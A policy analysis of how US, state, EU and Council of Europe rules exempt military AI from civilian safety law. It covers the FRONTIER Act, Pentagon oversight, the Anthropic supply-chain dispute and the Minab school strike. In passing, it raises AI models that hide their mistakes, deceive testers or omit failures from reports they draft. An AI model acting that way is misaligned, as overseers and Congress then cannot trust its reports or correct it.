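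Section 4(d)(3) goes further by letting developers delay publishing a whole report. A developer must normally publish a report on a new or substantially changed frontier model's intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments before or when it releases the model. If a customer's confidentiality terms exist "for reasons of security or national security", the developer may wait to publish until it first releases the model without such terms. But the Under Secretary must have the report by the time that customer gets the model.

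This is a deferral, which postpones publication while a government body gets the information at once. It would suit a model the military tries out a few months before everyone else. But the deferral has no time limit, so if only the military ever used the model, the public might never see the report. The clause also covers "security" in general, so it could apply to a private release to a few banks. It doesn't postpone the developer's safety framework or its incident reports.

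The deferral would make little difference for much of GenAI.mil, because the developers would already have published reports on the civilian versions. It would matter for a custom military version. The bill requires a new report when a change to how a model is deployed is significant enough to need a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Removing a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks would probably qualify, but only if a danger remained after excluding lawful federal activity.

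### Could Commerce stop a military model?

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day, and people who willfully disobeyed could go to prison.

The Defense Department could probably ignore such an order. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and any other "person" who knowingly acts in concert with them, and courts normally assume that "person" does not include the federal government. The developer might have to stop supplying updates and technical support, but the department could keep running the copy it already had. If the department refused to stop, Commerce would have the same problem the EPA had at Tyndall. It would need the Justice Department to take the case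 to court, and the Justice Department does not sue other federal agencies.

The Commerce Secretary could limit an order to particular users or purposes, and so could suspend a model for the public while letting the armed forces keep using it, even if the bill had no federal-activity exclusion. This weakens the argument that a broad exclusion is necessary to protect military operations from a civilian regulator. A defender of the exclusion could reply that the military should not have to rely on the Commerce Secretary's goodwill in wartime, but the Commerce and Defense Secretaries work for the same president.

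Within three days, each order would go to the congressional committees that handle commerce and the judiciary, with a classified annex if necessary. The recipients do not include the armed services and intelligence committees, whose members and staff are most used to examining secret military programs.

### Two gaps at the edges

If the Defense Department trained a frontier model itself, the bill would probably not apply to that model. The bill regulates entities "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it requires a safety framework and an annual audit only from those with more than $50 million in revenue. The armed services are funded by a budget rather than by sales, so they would probably not meet that threshold. This gap is small while the department buys its models rather than training its own.

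The bill also exempts auditors, or licensed assessors, from most liability for harm from a catastrophic risk. A victim could sue them only over a death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The drafters probably didn't intend it, but the federal-activity exclusion could narrow this protection. Harm from lawful military activity would not count as a catastrophic risk, so an assessor that missed a flaw might be easier to sue over a military accident than over a civilian one.

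### Other federal proposals

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft leaked in October 2026. It covers risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*), a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's. But the Commerce Department could not block a model without persuading a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

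The critics Hashim quotes object mainly to this procedure and to the draft's weak standards for evaluators, not to its treatment of the military. But the procedure could still matter for military AI, because the court would have to consider how an order would harm the model's users. If the armed forces relied on the model, the developer could argue that blocking it would harm national security, even if the danger was to civilians. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

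In November, three House members announced the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports, create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and let states go further than the federal law. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not address military use, but they were still writing the bill's text. Jacobs defended the bill by saying that "No industry gets to police itself". The members will have to decide in the final text whether the same applies to government departments.

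### State laws

California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 all exclude the federal government's lawful activity from what they count as catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's exclusion uses the same words as California's.

The exclusion has less effect in a state law, because sovereign immunity already prevents California from ordering the Pentagon to publish a safety framework. The same clause in a federal bill would have more effect, because it would exempt agencies that Congress has the power to regulate.

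States have more power over federal contractors. They can generally apply the same rules to contractors as to any other company, but they can't single contractors out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a state law that made it easier for contractors' employees at the Hanford nuclear site to win workers' compensation, because the law applied only to people working for the federal government. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require AI developers to report stolen model weights if the rule covered all developers, but not if it covered only those that sell to the Pentagon.

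California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. For example, if a contract forbade the company to tell any outsider about a security breach on a classified network, the company would not have to report the breach to California. If the contract required only reasonable confidentiality, the company could probably still report it, since the state keeps incident reports out of public records.

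This clause could become the broadest exemption in the California law, because the Pentagon and the company write the contract and do not have to tell the state about the exemption. Unlike a presidential exemption from the hazardous waste law, it needs no yearly renewal or report to Congress. But even if a state's law had no such clause, a court would probably let a federal secrecy requirement override it. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on contracts, so a developer could not avoid its duties under the act by signing one.

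All three state laws may be short-lived. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers to report catastrophic risks and incidents or undergo outside audits, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the three laws as its targets. Even some supporters of federal regulation object to this sort of provision. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

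Losing the state laws could also matter for military incidents, because people near bases have often relied on local officials for warnings. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general read incident reports and sue developers over violations, but it would give state health and emergency offices no right to the reports.

All these laws also impose fairly light duties. States' stricter proposals have mostly failed, and the laws that passed largely match what the industry already does, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Ending the military exclusions would therefore extend only modest rules to military AI.

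### The European Union and the Council of Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the broadest exemption. Under article 2(3), it does not apply to AI systems when they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether the user is an army, a spy agency or a private contractor. Because the act's rules do not apply to these systems, they need no risk assessment, registration or incident report under the act, and its regulators have no authority over them.

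Most of the difficulty comes from the word "exclusively". The act's introductory recitals, which guide courts but do not bind them, explain how it should work for systems with more than one use. Take software that spots people in drone video:

- If a company sells it only to armies, the act does not apply.
- If the company sells the same software to armies and mountain rescue teams, it must meet the act's requirements, but an army that buys it may still use it for military purposes.
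- If an army buys software that was made for rescue teams, the army's use is exempt.
- If an army lends its military software to the police for crowd control, the act applies, and the police must make sure that the software complies.

The second rule is a sensible way to deal with shared technology because it keeps the commercial product under civilian law without letting a regulator supervise the army. The last rule is harder to enforce, because the police would have to show that software complied with requirements its maker never had to consider. A government could also avoid the act by calling the job national security instead of policing, and the act does not define the difference.

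EU courts might limit that tactic. In a 2020 case about French and Belgian telephone records, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But the privacy rules in that case still bound the phone companies. The AI Act's exemption is written into the act and covers private contractors, so the ruling may be less useful for limiting it.

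Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, such as a targeting program, while separate parts of the act cover the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that sells its model across Europe therefore still has to meet the rules for models, even if one of its customers is an army. It is less clear whether the developer must tell the EU about a serious incident inside an exempt military system, and, as in the United States, it might never find out about one.

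The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover defense, which the organization's founding statute also excludes. Countries need not apply the treaty to their national security activities, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.

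As written, that condition makes the national-security exemption narrower than the EU's. An intelligence agency that used AI to track opposition politicians could not claim that the exemption covered this. But the condition mostly repeats duties that countries already have, and the treaty creates no regulator to inspect the agency. The United States signed the convention in 2024, but signing alone does not bind it to the terms.

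### US guidance for federal agencies

The laws so far mostly regulate developers. The main civilian rules for how federal agencies use AI are in a 2025 White House memorandum, M-25-21, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. An agency that can't meet these requirements must stop using the system or get a waiver from its chief AI officer.

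The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. Federal law defines these as information systems that are used for intelligence, military command or weapons, are critical to military or intelligence missions, or handle classified information. Systems used for "routine administrative and business applications", such as payroll and personnel management, do not count as critical to missions.

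The exemption depends on the task rather than the department, as does OSHA's exception for uniquely military work. The memorandum would generally cover a tool that screens job applicants on an unclassified Army network, but it would not cover Maven's targeting work. Maven's budgeting work is less clear-cut, since it may be exempt from the civilian rules only because it runs on the same classified system as the targeting.

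The memorandum also exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the requirement that civilian agencies list their uses of AI every year and publish most of the list. So although the department must test a high-impact personnel tool that runs on an unclassified network, the public might not learn that the tool exists.

Outsiders also cannot enforce the memorandum, because it gives nobody a right to sue. OMB, which is part of the president's office, can rewrite it without asking Congress. The memorandum is closer to Carter's executive order on workplace safety than to the hazardous waste law, but it has no equivalent of OSHA's inspectors. The military has its own rules for the national security systems that the memorandum leaves out.

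| Law or proposal | What it leaves out | Kind of exemption | What still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Risks from lawful federal activity | From the rule, in part | Developers must report stolen weights and loss of control |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(d)(3) | Publication of reports on confidential releases | From public disclosure, through deferral | The Under Secretary gets the report at once |
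| California SB 53 | Risks from lawful federal activity, and duties that strictly conflict with a federal contract | From the rule, in part, and from disclosure if the contract requires secrecy | Other duties of developers |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Risks from lawful federal activity | From the rule, in part | Other duties of developers |
| EU AI Act, article 2(3) | Systems solely for military, defense or national security purposes | From the rule, outside enforcement and disclosure | Rules for products that also have civilian uses |
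| Council of Europe convention | Defense, and national security if a country chooses | From the rule | International law, including human rights law |
| OMB M-25-21 | National security systems | From the rule | The military's own rules |
| OMB M-25-21, list of AI uses | All Defense Department and intelligence agency uses | From disclosure | Precautions for high-impact AI outside national security systems |

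## What rules does the military apply to its own AI, and who checks?

Civilian guidance leaves most military AI to the military's own policies, which the president or the Defense Secretary can usually change without a vote in Congress. Both officials changed these policies in 2026, mainly to speed up adoption. The policies still call for testing and human judgment, but several of the offices that check compliance are understaffed. Outside the chain of command, only Congress and the courts can make a unit stop using an AI system.

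### The directive on autonomous weapons

The best-known rule is Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass realistic tests, and people must be able to intervene if it starts behaving in unintended ways.

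A group of senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as sailor-supervised guns that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military urgently needs a weapon, but cannot waive the legal review. The secretary must notify Congress of waivers, under a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

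All the reviewers work for the Defense Department, which reveals little about their decisions. In 2023 a department spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon.

The directive also barely covers software that recommends targets to a person. An officer using Maven selects each target, even if the officer does so quickly, so Maven probably does not need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

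The phrase "human judgment" is another weak point. The directive does not define it, and the department can rewrite the directive at any time, as the advocacy group ARI (2026) complained to Congress. The vagueness has some justification, because a sailor defending a ship has seconds to decide, while an officer planning a strike on a building may have days, and one fixed standard would suit neither. But the vagueness also lets the department decide case by case how much judgment is enough.

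On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to be public. The department must tell the congressional defense committees when it changes the directive, so their members may know more than the public does.

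### What the 2026 memorandum kept and dropped

Trump's order was part of a broader memorandum on AI in national security, which replaced one that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden's version came with a framework that sorted uses of AI by risk and banned a few outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from decisions critical to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. They also could not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

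Some uses were classed as "high-impact" rather than banned, such as identifying someone in real time from biometric data alone for military action. Agencies had to weigh the costs and benefits of these uses, get an evaluation from an independent reviewing authority, train operators and give staff a way to report problems. But agencies had sweeping discretion to waive these safeguards, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* pointed out. The reviewers were independent of the project but could belong to the same agency, so this was also a form of self-regulation.

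The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. It keeps the principle of testing and goes further in one respect by requiring every AI system that agencies adopt to be reliable and controllable. It bars agencies from using AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain accountable for following the Constitution and privacy law.

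The public text has no list of banned military uses, no high-impact category, no independent reviewer and no channel for whistleblowers. The loss of the nuclear ban matters less than it sounds because the fiscal 2025 defense act separately makes it US policy to require human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, but no similar law replaces the rule on casualty estimates.

Some of the missing safeguards may return in other documents. Officials had 90 days to write a policy for national security systems that matches the civilian guidance, M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate", and that guidance has a high-impact category. They had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for White House review, and a classified annex was also due. The privacy group EPIC titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The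 title fairly describes the published text, but outsiders cannot tell how many guardrails the annex restores.

### A safety program short of people

The department's January 2026 AI strategy aimed to make it an "AI-first" force. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alignment is the effort to make an AI system do what people intend. The argument may be right for a translation tool that could save lives now, but is much harder to accept for a system that helps choose targets.

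The strategy did not abolish the department's existing safety program, Responsible AI. That program is based on a 2021 memo with six broad tenets, including continuous monitoring, and on a 2022 plan with 64 tasks. The tenets are less binding than a department instruction, so a project that neglects them has not necessarily broken a rule.

In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found the program badly behind. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished. The department had completed about 55 percent, short of the 76 percent it had planned to reach by the end of fiscal 2025, as Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) noted. The division running the program had filled three of its ten authorized jobs. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials had other priorities, including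 a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. Most projects had at least begun to apply the tenets. Officials on six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and officials on four said the system's requirements did not align with the tenets. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the department reports, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is hard to add late. The Army brigade in the Potomac collision missed its own altitude violations because it lacked monitoring.

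The Defense Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and fix the staffing, but GAO said in late October that the department had done neither.

The program's place in the organization may matter as much as its size. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. That official's job includes getting new technology to the troops quickly. A senior official in the office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office move faster, and it probably does. But it also makes one official responsible for both safety and speed, which SUBSAFE avoids.

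### The outside checkers

Several bodies can examine military AI from outside the programs that build it:

| Checker | What it can see | What it can stop | Is it able to work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Test plans and results for weapons on its list | Full production of a major weapon must wait for its report, but a bad report is not a veto | Partly, after deep staff cuts |
| Defense Department inspector general | Nearly all department records, though the Secretary can block an inquiry on national-security grounds | Nothing directly | Yes |
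| GAO | Most records, including classified ones, but with weaker access to intelligence agencies | Nothing directly | Yes |
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Classified reports and briefings | Any program, if Congress bans it or cuts its funding | Yes, but they rely on the department for information |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism programs | Nothing directly | Doubtful, since it lost its quorum in January 2025 |

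The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. It is the closest counterpart to the engineers who can refuse to certify a submarine. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. He projected savings of $300 million a year. By September 2025 staffing had recovered to 45.

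The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after barely changing for several years. Some of the drop came from programs that had finished testing or that the department had merged or canceled. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programs, often outside their expertise. GAO warned in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", though it did not identify a weapon where this had happened.

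The cuts may weaken oversight of AI more than oversight of older technologies. The reorganization closed the directorate responsible for emerging technologies, although it also created a new unit for cyber. The middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track route for buying weapons, falls outside the office's formal mandate, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on that route. Its staff worried that the services could use such routes to avoid the tests the law requires. The office would probably not oversee a chatbot for paperwork, since it is not a weapon.

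The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the AI office was overdue on some of its work. The public version is redacted, but it shows that the inspector general can examine military AI and publish at least some of the results. Two months later, Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, along with many of his counterparts at other agencies. The inspector general's office has kept working, and its 2026 evaluation of PFAS cleanup was quite critical. Future inspectors general may still be more careful about embarrassing an administration that can fire them.

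Congress has by far the most power, but its members depend on what the department tells them. Lawmakers gave the test office 60 days to report how the reorganization had affected its work, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. In August, senators wrote to Hegseth that the department had still given them no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The department now drafts some of its mandatory reports to Congress with AI. Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the AI office, said a report that would take 200 hours of staff time takes five with AI, according to Fortune (2026). The shortcut is understandable, since about 1,400 reports were due in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, but it is risky because an AI system could leave something out of a report on AI failures.

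The intelligence committees have a similar role for the spy agencies and do most of their work in secret. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could publish more, as it has on surveillance programs, but Trump removed three of its members in January 2025, leaving only one, too few to conduct formal business as a board. Even at full strength, it would have had little authority over Maven's role in a war with Iran, because its mandate covers counterterrorism rather than war.

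### Contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

A developer can also limit the military's use of its model by writing restrictions into the contract or training the model to refuse. The department has worked to remove the contractual limits. In January 2026 it adopted a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

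The agreements of May 2026 follow that policy. Vincent reported that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". That wording doesn't rule out fully autonomous weapons, which no US law bans, or the purchase of commercial data about Americans, which agencies can lawfully make without a warrant. Where the law is unclear, the department's own lawyers will usually decide first, and a company that disagrees may never learn of the decision.

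Anthropic refused similar contract changes, which would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a step that restricts its military business. Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other.

In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.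 The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so the Pentagon could keep treating Anthropic as a risk despite the company's victory in California.

The two sides disagree about who should decide how the military uses AI. The argument for the military is that it cannot plan an operation around software that a company might switch off halfway through, and that voters did not elect Anthropic. Anthropic replies that current models are not reliable enough for some uses, a technical judgment that a developer may be better placed to make. Neither court had to settle that question, because the California case was about retaliation and the appeals case was largely about security.

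The June memorandum made the government's position policy for all vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies whose repeated "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two White House advisers but need not report to Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to write the memorandum's principles into their contracts, according to its *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

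The approval rule makes sense for targeting software, since an unannounced update could be as dangerous as the flaw it was meant to fix. But if a developer discovered that a model it had already delivered sometimes hides its mistakes, it could fix the civilian version the same day and would need approval to fix the military one. The public text of the memorandum sets no deadline for responding to such a request.

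### What a company can see after handover

Developers of ordinary chatbots can usually scan conversations for misuse, suspend accounts, compare failures across millions of users and replace a faulty model overnight. They lose most of these abilities when a model runs on a classified network. Some companies may have staff with security clearances who help run the system, but their employees outside the network generally learn only what the customer tells them.

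The developer still knows how it trained the model, which version it delivered and how that version performed in the developer's own tests. Any training to refuse certain requests also remains in effect unless someone retrains the model. But the developer normally cannot see officers' questions, the model's answers, what other software the department connected to the model, or whether anyone acted on the result.

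Maven reportedly ran Claude during the opening attacks on Iran. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike that hit a school in Minab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). His statement is consistent with the government's claim in court that Anthropic could influence its models, because a company can shape the next version it delivers without knowing how anyone is using the current one.

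### The strike on a school in Minab

The strike killed about 120 children in southern Iran on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The site had stopped being part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, an Iranian military force, by 2016. A Guardian article quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that nobody updated a database, and that Maven then moved too fast for anyone to catch the mistake.

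That account is plausible but not established. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both could be right if the database listed the school as a military building, because Maven could have displayed the entry correctly and still helped officers attack it sooner. An officer using a paper list with the same error might have made the same choice. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials relied on outdated maps and databases, without modern AI.

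To tell how much AI contributed, an investigator would need to know whether a person or the software first proposed the building as a target, whether a language model had summarized the intelligence on it, and how long the officer spent reviewing it before approving the strike. It would also help to know whether recent images were available and whether the software displayed them. The department probably has records of most of this. If the only problem was the database, removing AI would not fix it. But a better database would be only a partial fix if officers approved targets in seconds because the software kept producing more.

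The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, almost nine months after the strike. That is not slow for a complicated investigation, since the NTSB took about a year to finish its report on the Potomac collision. But the NTSB published a preliminary report within six weeks, held public hearings and released much of the evidence during the investigation. The Pentagon could similarly have published the age of the intelligence or said whether AI had proposed the target, with sensitive details removed.

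The strike also shows that outsiders can learn little from an internal rule. Biden's framework, which set conditions on using AI to estimate civilian casualties, was still formally in force that day. The public does not know whether AI produced an estimate for the school or, if it did, whether anyone had tested the system as the framework required.

### Is there a public count of AI incidents?

The US government does not appear to publish any count of military AI incidents. The June memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions, attacks and data loss, but its public text does not use the term elsewhere or order agencies to count incidents. The department's figure of 378 counts uses of AI, not failures.

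Existing statistics do not give a full count of military AI failures. The services' mishap rates generally leave out a mistaken strike on a building, because the crew meant to hit that building. The department must report to Congress each year on civilians killed in its operations, but the law does not require it to state whether AI helped select the target. The public AI Incident Database, run by volunteers, relies heavily on news reports, so it would miss a failure that stayed on a classified network. A pending Senate bill would require reports from large contractors, but these would cover only what the contractors can see.

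## How strong is the case for a full exemption?

A full exemption would free military AI from civilian safety rules, outside enforcement, disclosure and liability. Hardly anyone explicitly asks for that, but officials, judges and scholars defend parts of it in strategy memos, court opinions and comments on bills. Most of their arguments have some merit, but they usually support less than a full exemption.

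### Secrecy

The Defense Department mainly worries that incident reports would show adversaries where its systems fail. In June 2026 it asked Congress to let it withhold unclassified records that reveal vulnerabilities. For example, if a targeting model often mistook yellow missile launchers for school buses, an enemy who read the incident report would paint its launchers yellow.

The department is right that publication can help adversaries, and this argument is stronger for AI than for pollution. A foreign army gains little from learning that a base's well contains solvents, but it can exploit a model's weakness as soon as it learns of it, and the weakness may persist in later versions. Even a count of incidents might reveal that a unit had started using a new system.

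An enemy learns nothing from a confidential report to an official with a clearance unless the report leaks. In 2015 the federal personnel agency disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, and a central file of military AI flaws would also be a tempting target. That risk is a good reason to limit who receives the details and to store them carefully, but not to forgo reports altogether. The House Armed Services Committee, which is generally friendly to the military, included a section on a Defense Department program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its fiscal 2027 defense bill.

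### Clearances and military knowledge

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning behind classified networks also "demands a classified AI development track" under government control. Such a track would leave little room for civilian regulators, most of whom lack security clearances and have no experience planning military operations.

The government can solve the clearance problem, as it did when EPA staff inspected Area 51, but it is harder to give civilian regulators the knowledge to judge military AI. A Commerce Department official may not know whether a 5 percent error rate in a targeting model is very bad or lower than the error rate of the tired officer it assists.

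But knowing about air strikes is little help in judging whether a company protected its model weights or whether a model deceives its testers. The military is short of people for that kind of work too, as the vacancies in its Responsible AI program show. Former officials and retired officers also have military knowledge, and a regulator could hire them. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists former service secretaries and retired senior officers among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

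### Speed

The Department of War's AI strategy (2026) lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers". It tells them to approach risk "as if we were at war" and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The reasoning is that a delayed tool cannot save people who die before it arrives.

In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles built to survive roadside bombs. The military did not buy such vehicles in large numbers until 2007, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates made them a priority. But the delay arose inside the military, and no civilian safety agency was involved. Many of the obstacles to military AI are also internal. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticizes the strategy that removed barriers to military AI but agrees that those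 barriers were "long overdue for removal".

Civilian AI law would usually add little delay. The strategy calls for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would normally have to publish its risk assessment by the day of that release, so the Pentagon would receive a model that had already been assessed. Incident reports are filed after the event, so they wouldn't delay deployment. The speed argument is strong in two situations. A custom model could be delayed longer, because removing a safeguard might require a new assessment, and an order suspending a model in the middle of a war could do real harm.

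Kane and Chaudhry add that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because troops stop using a model if nobody knows how it fails. That is plausible, but the war in Iran is not an obvious example, since US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days and used Maven heavily. Officers may instead have trusted the software too much. Kane and Chaudhry also warn about this, since a fluent answer with exact coordinates is easy to believe.

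### Commanders' judgment

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted the Navy to limit its use of sonar, which can injure whales, in training off southern California. A lower court ordered six precautions. The Navy challenged two, including a rule to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the Supreme Court sided with the Navy. Chief Justice John Roberts deferred to senior officers, who had said the limits would make the training less realistic. He also wrote that "military interests do not always trump other considerations".

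Deferring to the military makes the most sense in combat, where a commander often has to choose between a flawed tool and no tool. A model that misidentifies some targets may still lead to fewer civilian deaths than an exhausted officer working from a blurry photograph. A civilian regulator is poorly positioned to make that choice and would not bear its consequences.

The argument weakens the further an activity is from combat. The fuel at Red Hill was in storage, and the Black Hawk over the Potomac was on an evaluation flight. A commander can also weigh only the risks that someone has found and reported. If a spy copies a model from a military server, much of the danger falls on civilians who never accepted it and whom the commander has no duty to consult.

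### The law of war and Congress

Defenders of an exemption can also argue that military AI already has rules and oversight. In its June memorandum on AI, the White House attributes public trust in the military to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from voters to the troops. The law of war requires commanders to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off attacks if they expect excessive harm to civilians. Those rules suit an air strike much better than a civilian statute with a threshold of more than 50 deaths.

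Congress also included nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the fiscal 2026 defense act, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One created a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials whose tasks include writing policy on evaluating AI.

However, the law of war does not cover the theft of model weights in peacetime or a chatbot that invents a step in a repair manual. It also has no inspectors, so armed forces mostly investigate themselves. Many of the congressional provisions that Basumallik and colleagues counted were meant to speed up adoption. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, credit members of Congress with taking steps to regulate military AI but see important gaps in the protection of civilians. Congressional committees learn about failures mainly from the department, so a duty to report incidents would improve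 their oversight.

### The Constitution

The president commands the armed forces, and the administration regularly cites that power when it objects to defense legislation. The White House (2025) said a Senate defense bill raised "a number of constitutional issues", including some about the president's authority as commander in chief. The White House's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* lists several sections on military and foreign affairs that Trump said he would treat as subject to that authority. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a case about a shipyard worker's security clearance, the Supreme Court held that the president's power to control secrets comes from the Constitution and does not depend on Congress.

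But the Constitution also authorizes Congress to fund the armed forces and make rules for them. Even in *Egan*, the Court said judges hesitate to interfere in military affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Presidents have mostly accepted Congress's authority in environmental law. When Clinton wanted to keep the Area 51 reports secret, he used an exemption that Congress had written into the hazardous waste law and that had to be renewed every year.

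The constitutional argument is strongest against a law that would let a regulator halt an operation or force the president to share secrets with an official he does not trust. It is much weaker against duties on private companies, which are not part of the chain of command. A court would probably uphold a law requiring AI developers to report the theft of model weights, though the government could still object to disclosing classified details.

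### Do looser safety rules make a country safer?

Several of these arguments rest on the idea that safety rules slow a country down and that the faster country is safer. Vice President JD Vance, Google and OpenAI have all made versions of this argument. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even as a security policy.

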